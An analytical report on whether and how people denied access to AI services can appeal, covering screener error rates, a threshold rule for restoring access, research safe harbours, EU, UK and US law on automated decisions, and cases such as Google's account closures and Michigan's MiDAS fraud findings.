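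People may prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence, as Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review, which fits this explanation. People who misuse AI systems can also hope to influence a reviewer.

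Acceptance alone is therefore the weakest of the four arguments. If people value an appeal without knowing whether it works, a company can win their approval with an appeal that changes nothing. The stronger reasons to offer an appeal are that it restores access for people who should have it and improves the screener.

### The case against appeals, and some replies

Misusers can appeal too, and they can do so repeatedly. If reviewers wrongly grant 5% of misusers' appeals, and each new appeal goes to someone who doesn't know about the earlier ones, a misuser who appeals ten times has about a 40% chance of regaining access. A provider can prevent much of this by showing reviewers the earlier appeals and limiting repeat appeals unless they contain new evidence. Wrongly restoring an ordinary chatbot account also adds less danger, since a banned spammer can often open another account faster than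 anyone can answer an appeal.

Another objection is that a review can cost more than it is worth. If, hypothetically, a review costs $5 and one appeal in ten succeeds, each restoration costs $50. That is too much to spend on a single blocked request that the user could rephrase in seconds, but worth spending on an account that somebody's income depends on. The company pays for the review, but the user bears most of the loss from a wrongful ban, so a company that counts only lost subscriptions will review too few cases.

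An applicant for vetted access who left out a certificate can reapply instead of appealing, but reapplying cannot replace an appeal when the dispute is about past conduct. If a company has closed a user's account, the user has no application to resubmit, and opening a new account may look like an attempt to evade the ban.

Improving the screener may help far more people than offering appeals. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million users, the screener wrongly denied 49,950 people. Halving its false positive rate would spare about 25,000 of them. If instead a tenth of them appealed and reviewers restored access to 80% of those, only about 4,000 would get it back. A company that funds both from one budget therefore has a strong reason to improve the screener first.

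Appeals would still be necessary, because even a much better screener will deny some people whose honest requests look like dangerous ones. The identity checks that Wybitul proposes could prevent many of these denials, and he estimates that a basic one-time check costs less than $2 per user. However, the more dangerous categories of material would require professional certificates, which do not exist in every country. He therefore recommends that providers manually approve people who face such barriers in the meantime, so a person would decide the cases that the automated route fails to handle.

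### A rule for restoring access

Suppose a reviewer has read the file and puts the probability that the appellant is legitimate at q. Let B be the benefit of restoring a legitimate user and H the harm of restoring a misuser, both compared with leaving the denial in place. Restoring access then has an expected benefit of qB and an expected harm of (1 − q)H, so the reviewer should restore it when

qB > (1 − q)H

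Adding qH to both sides gives q(B + H) > H, and therefore

q > H ÷ (B + H)

If restoring a misuser does four times as much harm as restoring a legitimate user does good, the reviewer must be more than 80% sure (4 ÷ 5) that a user is legitimate before restoring access. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the reviewer must be more than 99.9% sure (1,000 ÷ 1,001). Total harm equals total benefit when the provider restores one misuser for every four legitimate users in the first case, or one for every thousand in the second.

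B and H include only what the decision changes. If a banned spammer can return the same afternoon with a new email address, restoring the old account adds little harm, so H is small. B is small for a user who can do the same work just as well with a rival product. Both are hard to estimate, and for weapons H is an average over many people who would fail and a very few who might cause a catastrophe. The rule is still useful because, to apply it, a provider has to state how it weighs one kind of mistake against the other.

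It can also reveal a badly set screener. In the example of 10 million users, about 85% of the people denied were legitimate. If the appellants were a typical mix of those denied, q would be 85% before anyone reviewed a case, already above the 80% standard. A provider in that position should raise its screener's threshold or add a further check before denying anyone, because on average its denials do more harm than good.

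The 99.9% standard requires more than 1,000 legitimate users for every misuser, but there are only about 5.5 among the people denied. To meet the standard, an appellant's evidence would have to be about 180 times as common among legitimate users as among misusers. A well-written explanation cannot do this, since a capable misuser could write one too.

### Why different denials need different standards

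Reviewers should usually apply something near the lower standard to an ordinary account ban. The user may lose years of notes and a tool needed for work, while most misusers who regained access could have found the same help elsewhere. A provider that demanded near-certainty before restoring access would keep out many honest people to stop a modest amount of abuse. H is much larger for an account closed over evidence of a planned attack, so the standard should be much higher.

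Approving a request for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities requires far more certainty, because one mistaken approval could harm many people who had no part in the decision. The standard depends on the ratio of H to B, so it can differ between applicants. A laboratory developing a vaccine may have much more to gain from access than a curious student, which lowers the ratio somewhat, and the laboratory can usually provide better evidence.

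A provider can also lower H instead of demanding more proof. Wybitul suggests that, in borderline cases, a system could answer the user but keep more detailed logs and add safety checks. If this reduced the harm from 1,000 times the benefit to 50 times, the required certainty would fall from 99.9% to 98%. The provider could also restore someone's ordinary account while still withholding answers about pathogens, so that doubt about the dangerous capability does not block access to everything else.

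A high standard of proof does not justify refusing a review. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, about 4,000 people considered decisions ranging from a coffee-shop gift card to a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial and a sizeable fine. They were keener to have a person involved when more was at stake. Providers can sensibly use what the user stands to lose to decide whether to offer a review, but the possible harm to others should determine how much proof the reviewer requires. A virologist whose research has stopped has a strong claim to a careful review, but the reviewer may still uphold the denial.

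When a denial does little harm and an automated check can correct it, as with a mistaken age estimate, human review is worth offering mainly to people for whom that check fails.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did.

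In their outline, researchers would register their names, institutions, topics and timetable in advance, including any subjects that break the usage policy. If a screener later flagged a registered account, the company would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, whether the flagged activity matched the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the reporting rules. A researcher suspended after this check could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, under written criteria and a deadline of, for example, 30 days. The company could also ask the researcher's university whether it stood by the work.

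Registration makes the reviewer's job easier because a plan filed before a flag is better evidence than an explanation written after the ban. The test of institutional membership is the weak point. An artist who investigates an image generator alone might fail it, yet Longpre and colleagues use such a case to show why researchers need protection. They also acknowledge that their proposal needs a fuller answer to its critics and more evidence about the risk of misuse.

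OpenAI responded to an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper by extending its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney but not at Anthropic, Google, Meta or Cohere. Anthropic now has one too. Harrington and Vermeulen still judged in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (August 2024) that few developers had adequate appeals, and they recommended a fast track for researchers.

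The vetted-access programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI now run for security work resemble the registration step, since applicants explain themselves in advance. But the companies choose the members themselves. Longpre and colleagues wanted universities, non-profits or a public body to share that power, because a company may favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. An appeal to the same company does little to correct that favouritism.

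### When a government influences the list

Sometimes a government, rather than the company, decides to deny access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Anthropic suspended the models for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Appealing to Anthropic would not have helped a customer, because Anthropic had no complaint against the customer and no power to lift the order.

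The US government also helped decide who could use new models early. De Mooy wrote in August 2026 that roughly 100 organisations had access, and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. She argued that smaller firms, researchers and civil society groups would never have the standing to negotiate a place. RUSI asked both companies and governments who sets the levels of access, by what published criteria, and what the people left out can do about it.

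De Mooy recommends that developers whose models the government restricts receive written reasons and an appeal to a different government authority. An organisation left off the access list would need a separate right to both. It would also need published criteria, because without them it could not show that it met the rules, and a reviewer would have nothing to compare the refusal with.

One objection to publishing the criteria is that it would help hostile applicants and reveal secrets. De Mooy points out that US export controls have for decades published technical thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is imperfect, because an organisation's trustworthiness can't be measured the way a key's length can. But a government could at least publish the kinds of organisation that qualify and the evidence they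 must provide, as Anthropic already does for its own programme. Appeals would then have to go to an office with the power to change the list.

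## When does the law require a human review?

People who lose access to an AI service have no general legal right to a human review in the European Union, the United Kingdom, California or Colorado. Users in the EU and the UK have the strongest claim, because data protection law there covers any automated decision that affects a person seriously enough, whatever the decision is about. California and Colorado list the kinds of decision that qualify, such as hiring and lending, and neither list includes access to an AI service. The most explicit rule on closed accounts is an EU directive for people who find work through apps such as Uber, but it does not cover someone who only uses an AI system to do a job.

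### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and either has a legal effect or "similarly significantly affects" that person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, explain their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

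A banned user can therefore rely on Article 22 only if software alone closed the account and the effect was serious. If a competent employee really made the decision, the article gives no right to a second opinion, even if the employee was wrong. If software alone made a decision with a serious effect and no exception applies, the company has broken the law, and a later appeal does not make the decision lawful.

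Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals. If Anthropic denies a penetration-testing firm access to its offensive tier, the firm has no rights under Article 22, but an individual researcher who is denied access for defensive work might.

### When someone else's score is the decision

Many companies buy part of their screening from other firms, and the Court of Justice of the European Union considered who is responsible in such cases in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated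 the score and SCHUFA would have owed her nothing under Article 22.

The ruling makes it harder for an AI company to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the screener recommends. Its effect on identity checks is less certain. SCHUFA calculates scores for its own business, but a verification company such as Persona usually works on a client's instructions, so the AI company would probably remain responsible. If software alone decided that an individual in the EU had failed Daybreak verification, and this seriously affected them, OpenAI would need an employee with the power to change the result, which its support staff lack.

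The court ruled on explanations in Dun & Bradstreet Austria in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the company had used and how, in terms she could understand. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but the company could, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If it claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

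An AI company could not then refuse all explanations on the ground that details help people misuse its systems. It could still argue for withholding some details, such as the exact phrases that trigger a classifier. OpenAI closed the account of a recruiter, tanwe, for "Cyber Abuse". If the reason was that CVs describing exploit development had raised the score, tanwe would have learned a good deal from being told so.

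### Is losing an AI account serious enough?

The Court of Justice has not decided whether losing an AI account "similarly significantly affects" someone. The GDPR's examples of such an effect are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Guidelines from European data protection regulators, revised in 2018, say a decision may also qualify if it significantly affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a prolonged or permanent effect, or leads to exclusion or discrimination.

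On those criteria, a programmer who permanently loses the tool needed for a client's project has a fair argument. The company can reply that rival products exist and that the programmer can still work. That reply is weaker if the programmer has built software around one model, or if other companies are likely to refuse them for the same reason. Someone who used a free chatbot for recipes would probably lose the argument.

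Article 22 also covers decisions with a legal effect, and the regulators' guidelines give the cancellation of a contract as an example. Closing a paid account normally ends a contract, so under the guidelines the subscriber would not need to show that the loss was comparable to being refused a loan. A company might answer that the guidelines are not binding and that ending a cheap monthly subscription is too trivial to count. The case of the phone customer who was refused a €10 contract suggests that a small price does not rule out a claim, but the judges were asked about the explanation she was owed, not about how much the refusal mattered.

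The closest court decision concerns social media. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in favour of Danny Mekić, a researcher. X had made his account harder to find after its software flagged a post. The court treated the restriction as an automated decision that significantly affected him, partly because he used the account professionally, even though X had not closed it. The ruling supports users of AI systems who can show that losing access harmed their work, but it does not bind courts elsewhere, and losing an audience is a different harm from losing a tool.

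Smaller restrictions, such as a blocked request or a move to the teenage version of ChatGPT, are much less likely to qualify, because they are usually brief or easy to correct. That could change for an adult who has no accepted document and stays in the teenage version for months.

### How a court recognises a symbolic review

A company can defeat a claim under Article 22 by showing that a person took part in the decision, so courts have to ask whether that person's involvement was real. According to the regulators' guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

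The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its systems found signs of fraud, and the drivers claimed that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had examined the cases. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that its employees spoke to the drivers before closing their accounts, or explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. The court concluded that their involvement had been little more than symbolic, and it ordered Uber to explain the closures.

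Uber also argued that explanations would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court did not accept this as a reason to tell the drivers almost nothing. In a companion ruling the same day, it required Uber to disclose more about the automated systems that affected drivers' work.

The rulings show that having a review team proves little, though they do not require a company to interview everyone it bans. An AI company in the same position would need records of who looked at the account, what that person saw and whether the user was able to respond. A single employee who read the relevant conversations and could reject the screener's finding would be better evidence than several who clicked "approve".

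None of the laws discussed here sets a minimum time for reading a case, though a very short review could be evidence that nobody considered the facts.

### What the digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Part of it would rewrite Article 22, replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when companies may make them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

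AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described this as a move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected on similar grounds. The clarification about necessity could matter a great deal to AI companies. Without it, a user could argue that a company doesn't need to ban people automatically whenever it could have hired staff to make those decisions.

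Member states then backed away from changing the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that those changes appeared to have been dropped from an early compromise text. By May, a further draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), had restored the wording that frames the article as a right but reopened part of the question. In its explanatory notes, the governments still appear to accept that a company may automate a decision that a human could have made. They also ask a company with several equally effective automated methods to choose the least intrusive one.

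Under all of these versions, a person could still ask for human intervention after an automated decision based on a contract or consent. For someone already banned, the dispute over the omnibus therefore matters less than whether the ban was serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Two summaries, the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, list several changes to the GDPR but do not mention Article 22. Negotiations with the European Parliament could begin only after Parliament had agreed its own position. As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 still applies.

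The EU's AI Act provides for an explanation, but not a human review, of some decisions made with the help of high-risk AI systems. Its list of high-risk uses covers fields such as recruitment, education and credit, but does not include closing a chatbot account.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires more than Article 22 of the GDPR, but it covers fewer AI services. Under Article 20 of the Act, users can complain free of charge for at least six months after a platform removes their content, or suspends or closes their account, because something they supplied was illegal or broke the platform's terms. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means", and must give reasons for its decision.

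The user does not have to prove that the loss was serious. But the wording does not guarantee that a person will study each complaint. A platform could have software propose the answers while employees supervise it, and the act does not specify how close that supervision must be.

Article 21 governs the outside settlement bodies, which national regulators certify. A body normally has 90 days to decide a dispute, and the user pays little or nothing. The platform must take part in good faith but does not have to accept the result. Small companies are exempt from both articles.

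Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which store users' information and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot does not fit that description. A conversation or small program that a user publishes for anyone to open might fit it, unless publishing is only a minor feature of the service. Search engines are a separate category in the act, and a search feature does not by itself bring a chatbot under either article.

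According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the act. Anthropic does not list them in its overview, but it describes blocking web addresses that lead to illegal or prohibited material. Its outside search provider does some of this blocking at Anthropic's direction. Anthropic also says it takes action against accounts as part of its work on the covered services.

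Some account closures may therefore carry the stronger rights, but Anthropic's description does not establish that all of them do. Article 20 would plausibly apply to a user who lost an account for publishing a fraudulent page through Claude. It is less likely to apply to a virologist whose private questions triggered a weapons classifier. It would also be harder to apply to a user banned for living in an unsupported country, because the article concerns content the user supplied, not the user's location.

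The act also requires companies that store users' content to give a statement of reasons when they restrict an account because of that content, and to disclose whether they used automated means to make the decision. This duty extends beyond public platforms, but it is unclear to what extent a chatbot that saves conversations counts as a storage service. Where the duty applies, the general notices that many banned users describe would probably not satisfy it.

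A 2019 EU regulation gives separate rights to businesses that sell to consumers through an online platform, including the right to be given reasons for a suspension and a way to complain. A developer who sells an app through an AI company's store might qualify, but a firm that only pays to use a model would not. The Commission wanted to repeal the regulation as part of the omnibus. In the May draft, the Council of the EU would keep the regulation's rules on suspensions and complaints.

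### The strongest rule protects only platform workers

The Platform Work Directive applies to companies, such as taxi and delivery services, that organise paid work through apps or websites and use automated systems to manage it. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. This goes further than a right of appeal, because the company may not leave the original decision to software.

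The company must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and the worker can discuss the decision with a contact person who has the necessary training and authority. The worker can then request a review, and the company must give a precise written answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Employees who oversee the automated systems must have the power to override them, and the company may not dismiss or punish these employees for using that power.

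EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a worker generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law in the meantime.

The directive protects only platform workers. A freelance translator who uses Claude is not a platform worker for Anthropic, because Anthropic supplies a tool and does not organise the translator's jobs. Someone who labels data for AI companies through an online labour platform may be covered, but only for their account on that platform. The translator has no right to a human decision under the directive, even though they may lose as much income as the data labeller.

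### The UK now permits more automation

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A company can now make most significant decisions by software alone without having to show that it needed to for a contract or had the person's explicit consent.

When the law allows an automated decision, the company must tell the person about it, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, which can include the face scans in an identity check.

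The new articles treat a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". A minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement and what counts as a significant effect, so the government could settle whether losing an AI account qualifies. Until it does, a banned user in Britain faces the same uncertainty as one in France, but has less chance of proving that the automated ban was unlawful from the start.

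### California and Colorado list the decisions that count

The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) finalized the state's rules on automated decisions. The rules cover larger businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in a "significant decision" about a Californian. These decisions concern financial services, housing, education, work or health care, according to a summary in The National Law Review.

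A business must generally let people opt out of such software. Under the "human appeal exception", it doesn't have to if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must be able to interpret the software's output and consider other relevant information, including what the person sends. California therefore does not require a human appeal in every listed case, but companies have a reason to offer one, because otherwise they may have to run a second process for everyone who opts out.

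Companies that already use the software for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to issue the required notices, according to Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm. A company that relies on the exception must explain in its notice how to appeal.

Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect in its original form. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

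Colorado's list resembles California's but adds insurance and essential government services. The law also covers systems that only "materially influence" a decision, so a company cannot avoid it just by having an employee make the final decision. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a summary written before the final House amendment, the company has 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the software's role in plain language, and the person can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

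People can also correct false facts about themselves, but Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes that this right excludes opinions, predictions and scores. For example, someone could correct a wrong employer on their file but could not demand a lower risk score as a correction. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. A person refused a review can complain to the attorney general but gains no new right to sue.

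Closing a chatbot account is not normally a decision on either state's list. A security tester might argue that they lose work without Claude, but Anthropic decided whether they could use its software, not whether a client should hire them. The argument would be stronger if the AI service were part of something listed. If a university's screener shut a student out of an AI tutor required for a course, the student could reasonably call it a decision about education.

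### Which rights fit which denials

The table assumes that software made the original decision. "Possible" means that a user has a serious argument, but no court has settled the question for AI services. The last row is for comparison.

| Denial | Article 22 (EU) or Articles 22A–22D (UK) | Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Platform Work Directive | California and Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
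| Closed account | Possible, especially for subscribers and people who need it for work | Possible if the ban concerns content on a covered public feature | No | Not listed |
| Blocked request | Unlikely, because the effect is usually brief | Unlikely in a private chat | No | Not listed |
| Adult given the teenage version | Unlikely if a quick check corrects it | Unlikely, because the reason is age and not content | No | Not listed |
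| Failed identity check | Possible for an individual who loses important access | Unlikely, for the same reason | No | Not listed, unless the check controls a listed service |
| Individual refused vetted access, or removed from it | Possible if it seriously affects the person's work | Unlikely | No | Not listed |
| Organisation refused vetted access, or removed from it | No, because only individuals are protected | Unlikely | No | No |
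| Courier's account closed by a delivery app | Yes, if the courier loses significant income | Unlikely | Yes, once in national law | Probably, as a decision about work |

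## What can a human reviewer find that an automated screener misses?

A human reviewer can obtain evidence the screener never had, such as a contract that permits a security tester to attack a client's network. A reviewer can also judge the same evidence better, for example by noticing that a user pasted malicious code to ask how to remove it. In the best-documented cases involving individual people, review helps mostly by adding new evidence. Many other mistakes come from faulty rules, which reviewers can easily miss when they read one file at a time.

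Whether human reviewers catch errors through better judgement or through new evidence affects what a provider should fund. Reviewers with better judgement could decide appeals from the provider's own logs, without asking the user anything. Reviewers who need new evidence must let the user send it and then check whether it is genuine.

### What a reviewer can establish

A user's purpose and permission are hard to determine from a log. A penetration test, for example, is lawful because of an agreement between the tester and the client. A reviewer can check the account's activity against the dates and systems in the contract, then call the client on a number from the client's own website. The call is useful because forging a contract is much easier than persuading a real company to confirm it.

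Identity mix-ups are easier to settle, as the FBI's checks on gun buyers show. The FBI compares a buyer's name, date of birth and other details with criminal and other records, so it can refuse someone whose details resemble those of a person with a conviction. On appeal, the buyer can send fingerprints, which show whether the record is theirs. If it is, court papers may still show that a judge dismissed the charge or set the conviction aside. Fingerprints and court papers give the examiner new evidence, while studying the original match for longer would reveal little.

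The FBI ran 25.05 million firearm background checks in 2025, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* (2026). At a hypothetical rate of one mistaken refusal per 10,000 checks, about 2,500 refusals a year would need correcting.

AI companies that screen people against lists of names could mistake one person for another. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that providers of biological AI tools refuse anyone on certain US government lists, such as the Treasury's list of sanctioned people. A biologist who shares a name with someone on that list would need a way to prove they are a different person.

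Sometimes someone other than the owner misuses an account, such as a thief who has taken it over or a child who has borrowed a phone. A mother in Colorado lost her Google account after her nine-year-old used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), a post on Michael Tsai's blog. The NZ Herald describes a similar case, in which a seven-year-old made the video on a tablet logged into his mother's account. The Colorado mother took weeks to discover what had happened, so she could not have told Google before then that her son had uploaded the video.

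When a screener mistakes quoted material for a request, a human reviewer might need only better judgement to catch the error. A recruiter, tanwe, lost a ChatGPT account after pasting in candidates' CVs. Tanwe wrote that the prompts asked only for the text to be summarised and classified. If so, a reviewer could see from the prompts alone that tanwe had not asked for help with an attack. Misusers can also disguise a harmful request as a quotation, so the reviewer has to check what the user wanted the model to do with the text.

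### Google and the father's photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals, and his wife sent pictures to a doctor at a nurse's request. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) identifies him only as Mark. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where software for recognising new images of child abuse flagged them. A Google moderator would have looked at them next, according to the newspaper. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the photos. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. He also lost his phone number, because Google supplied his phone service.

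Mark explained the infection in an appeal, but Google refused it within days without giving a reason. The San Francisco police, who had a warrant for everything in the account, concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark appealed again with the police report, and Google refused again.

Google also closed the account of a father in Houston, Cassio, who had taken similar photos for a paediatrician. He showed a detective his messages with the doctor, and the police quickly cleared him. The reporter Kashmir Hill later told Pixel Envy that neither father recovered his account, though one retrieved some data that Google had given to the police (*From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*).

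Google's moderators looked at the same photos as the software and agreed with it, so human review did not help either man. The detective in Houston also had the messages, which showed why the photos had been taken. Google had consulted paediatricians to help its reviewers recognise conditions that might appear in medical photos, but its head of child safety operations, Claire Lilley, said reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's pictures. A photo can fail to show a condition that the child has, so confirmation from the doctor would have tested Mark's explanation more directly.

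A further review can also find evidence against the user. Lilley said that one such review of Mark's account had found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought it sounded like a private family moment. Google did not have to follow the police's conclusion, because a user can break a company's rules without committing a crime. But when it rejected Mark's first appeal, it gave him no explanation that he could answer.

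The mother in Colorado got her account back after four months, once the newspaper raised her case with Google. Google now reviews appeals in child-safety cases up to twice, and says one of its reviewers will re-evaluate the second appeal if the user sends more information. A parent can therefore send medical records, although Google does not say how much weight it gives them.

### Michigan's fraud findings

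From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. The state later reviewed the fraud findings that claimants had not appealed, counting those the computer had made alone separately from those it had passed to an investigator.

| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
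| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The figures come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). An often-quoted higher error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, who waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

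Reviewers reversed findings about half as often when an investigator had taken part. Human involvement may have prevented many errors, but the agency did not choose the cases for investigators at random, so those cases may have differed from the others from the start. A 44% reversal rate is also very poor for cases in which staff had taken part and there had been contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

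The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), issued partway through the review, gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals, all in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had originally spread a worker's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. For example, someone might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the remaining eight. The employer would report $6,500 for the quarter, which averages $500 for each of its 13 weeks, so the person would appear to have worked while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method.

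Another 15% of the reversals followed new information that the agency got by contacting the claimant, and 7.5% followed information that arrived after the original decision. New or late evidence therefore explains 22.5% of the reversals. In 5%, the agency found that it had not overpaid the claimant, which may have come from a better reading of the same file.

The averaging rule accounts for most of the rest, and it had produced false accusations even when staff were involved. Missing evidence also contributed to this problem, because the agency often had difficulty getting employers to provide the weekly wage records that would have shown when each person worked. During the review, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied the record.

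These reasons cover only part of the review, so better judgement may have mattered more in the rest. The Talent Investment Agency said that in most reversals across the whole review, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. It did not explain how its reviewers judged intent. The reviewers may have learned something new, or interpreted the same discrepancy more sensibly than the computer had.

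Michigan's ordinary appeals also suggest that new evidence matters. The agency noted that hearings often reveal facts it didn't have, and judges reversed or modified 41% of its decisions in the year to September 2016.

An AI company could make a mistake like Michigan's if, for example, its screener treated everyone on a university's network as one person with hundreds of accounts and banned them. A reviewer who opened a single student's file would see a long list of linked accounts and might uphold the ban, but a reviewer who sorted a month of appeals by network would notice that nearly all of them came from the same campus.

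### What software sees better

A reviewer who reads a single file can also miss evidence against the user. Software can compare an account with millions of others and find that 40 of them share a payment card or send almost the same prompts, even though each might look innocent on its own. It can also add up small signs over months, which a person with only a few minutes could not do.

Even simple monitoring of the number and pattern of a user's queries can reveal unusual use, according to several experts interviewed for *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, published the report.

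Feldman and colleagues suggest having software compare a researcher's behaviour with the purpose they declared, and having a person review the case before the provider suspends or revokes access. If someone developing an influenza vaccine generates sequences that resemble viral proteins, the reviewer can see that the project explains them. The same sequences would be suspicious from someone who had said they were studying mitochondria, but that researcher may have started a new project, and the reviewer can check whether they have.

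This arrangement works only if the reviewer sees what the software found. If a provider shows the reviewer one account and the user's explanation, but not the 39 linked accounts, a misuser with a good story is more likely to get past the reviewer than past the screener.

### A ladder of checks

Carter and Butchello set out which new evidence to ask for. They rank biological AI tools in four levels by how much they could help with misuse, from hardly at all to a great deal, and add checks at each level. Users of a level 4 tool must also pass the checks for the lower levels.

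| Risk level of the tool | What the user must show | Examples of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | None |
| 2 | A link to a suitable institution or group | Automated check of an email address or phone number; institutional email address; membership of a relevant group |
| 3 | Identity, and a reason to use the tool | Phone or video call, or government identity document; publications or conference appearances |
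| 4 | A specific project that requires the tool | Grant documents; evidence that the institution supports or oversees the project; contact with a colleague who knows the plans |

These checks apply to people who want a complete copy of the tool. The requirements are one level lower for people who use it through the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor them and revoke their access.

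Software can do most of the checking at level 2. At level 3 it can compare a face with an identity document, but a list of publications is harder to use, because many scientists share a name and an impostor can claim someone else's record. The call at this level confirms identity, which is easier than judging someone's honesty from a conversation. At level 4, a colleague of the applicant can answer questions that aren't on any form, and might mention that the project ended last year. The reviewer should find the colleague through the institution, since an applicant could supply an accomplice's number.

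The framework describes how to grant initial access, but the same evidence could support an appeal. A researcher who failed at level 2 because their small company had no website could offer a grant letter or a colleague's confirmation instead.

Legitimate users who lack the usual evidence are the main reason to involve a human reviewer. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour well-funded, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, especially in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person to assess what users send, rather than relying on automated checks. The framework also accepts a "reasonable explanation" when other evidence falls short, and somebody has to judge what is reasonable. Reviewers need relevant knowledge to judge new evidence, because someone who knows nothing about research in Kenya may not recognise good evidence from a Kenyan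 laboratory.

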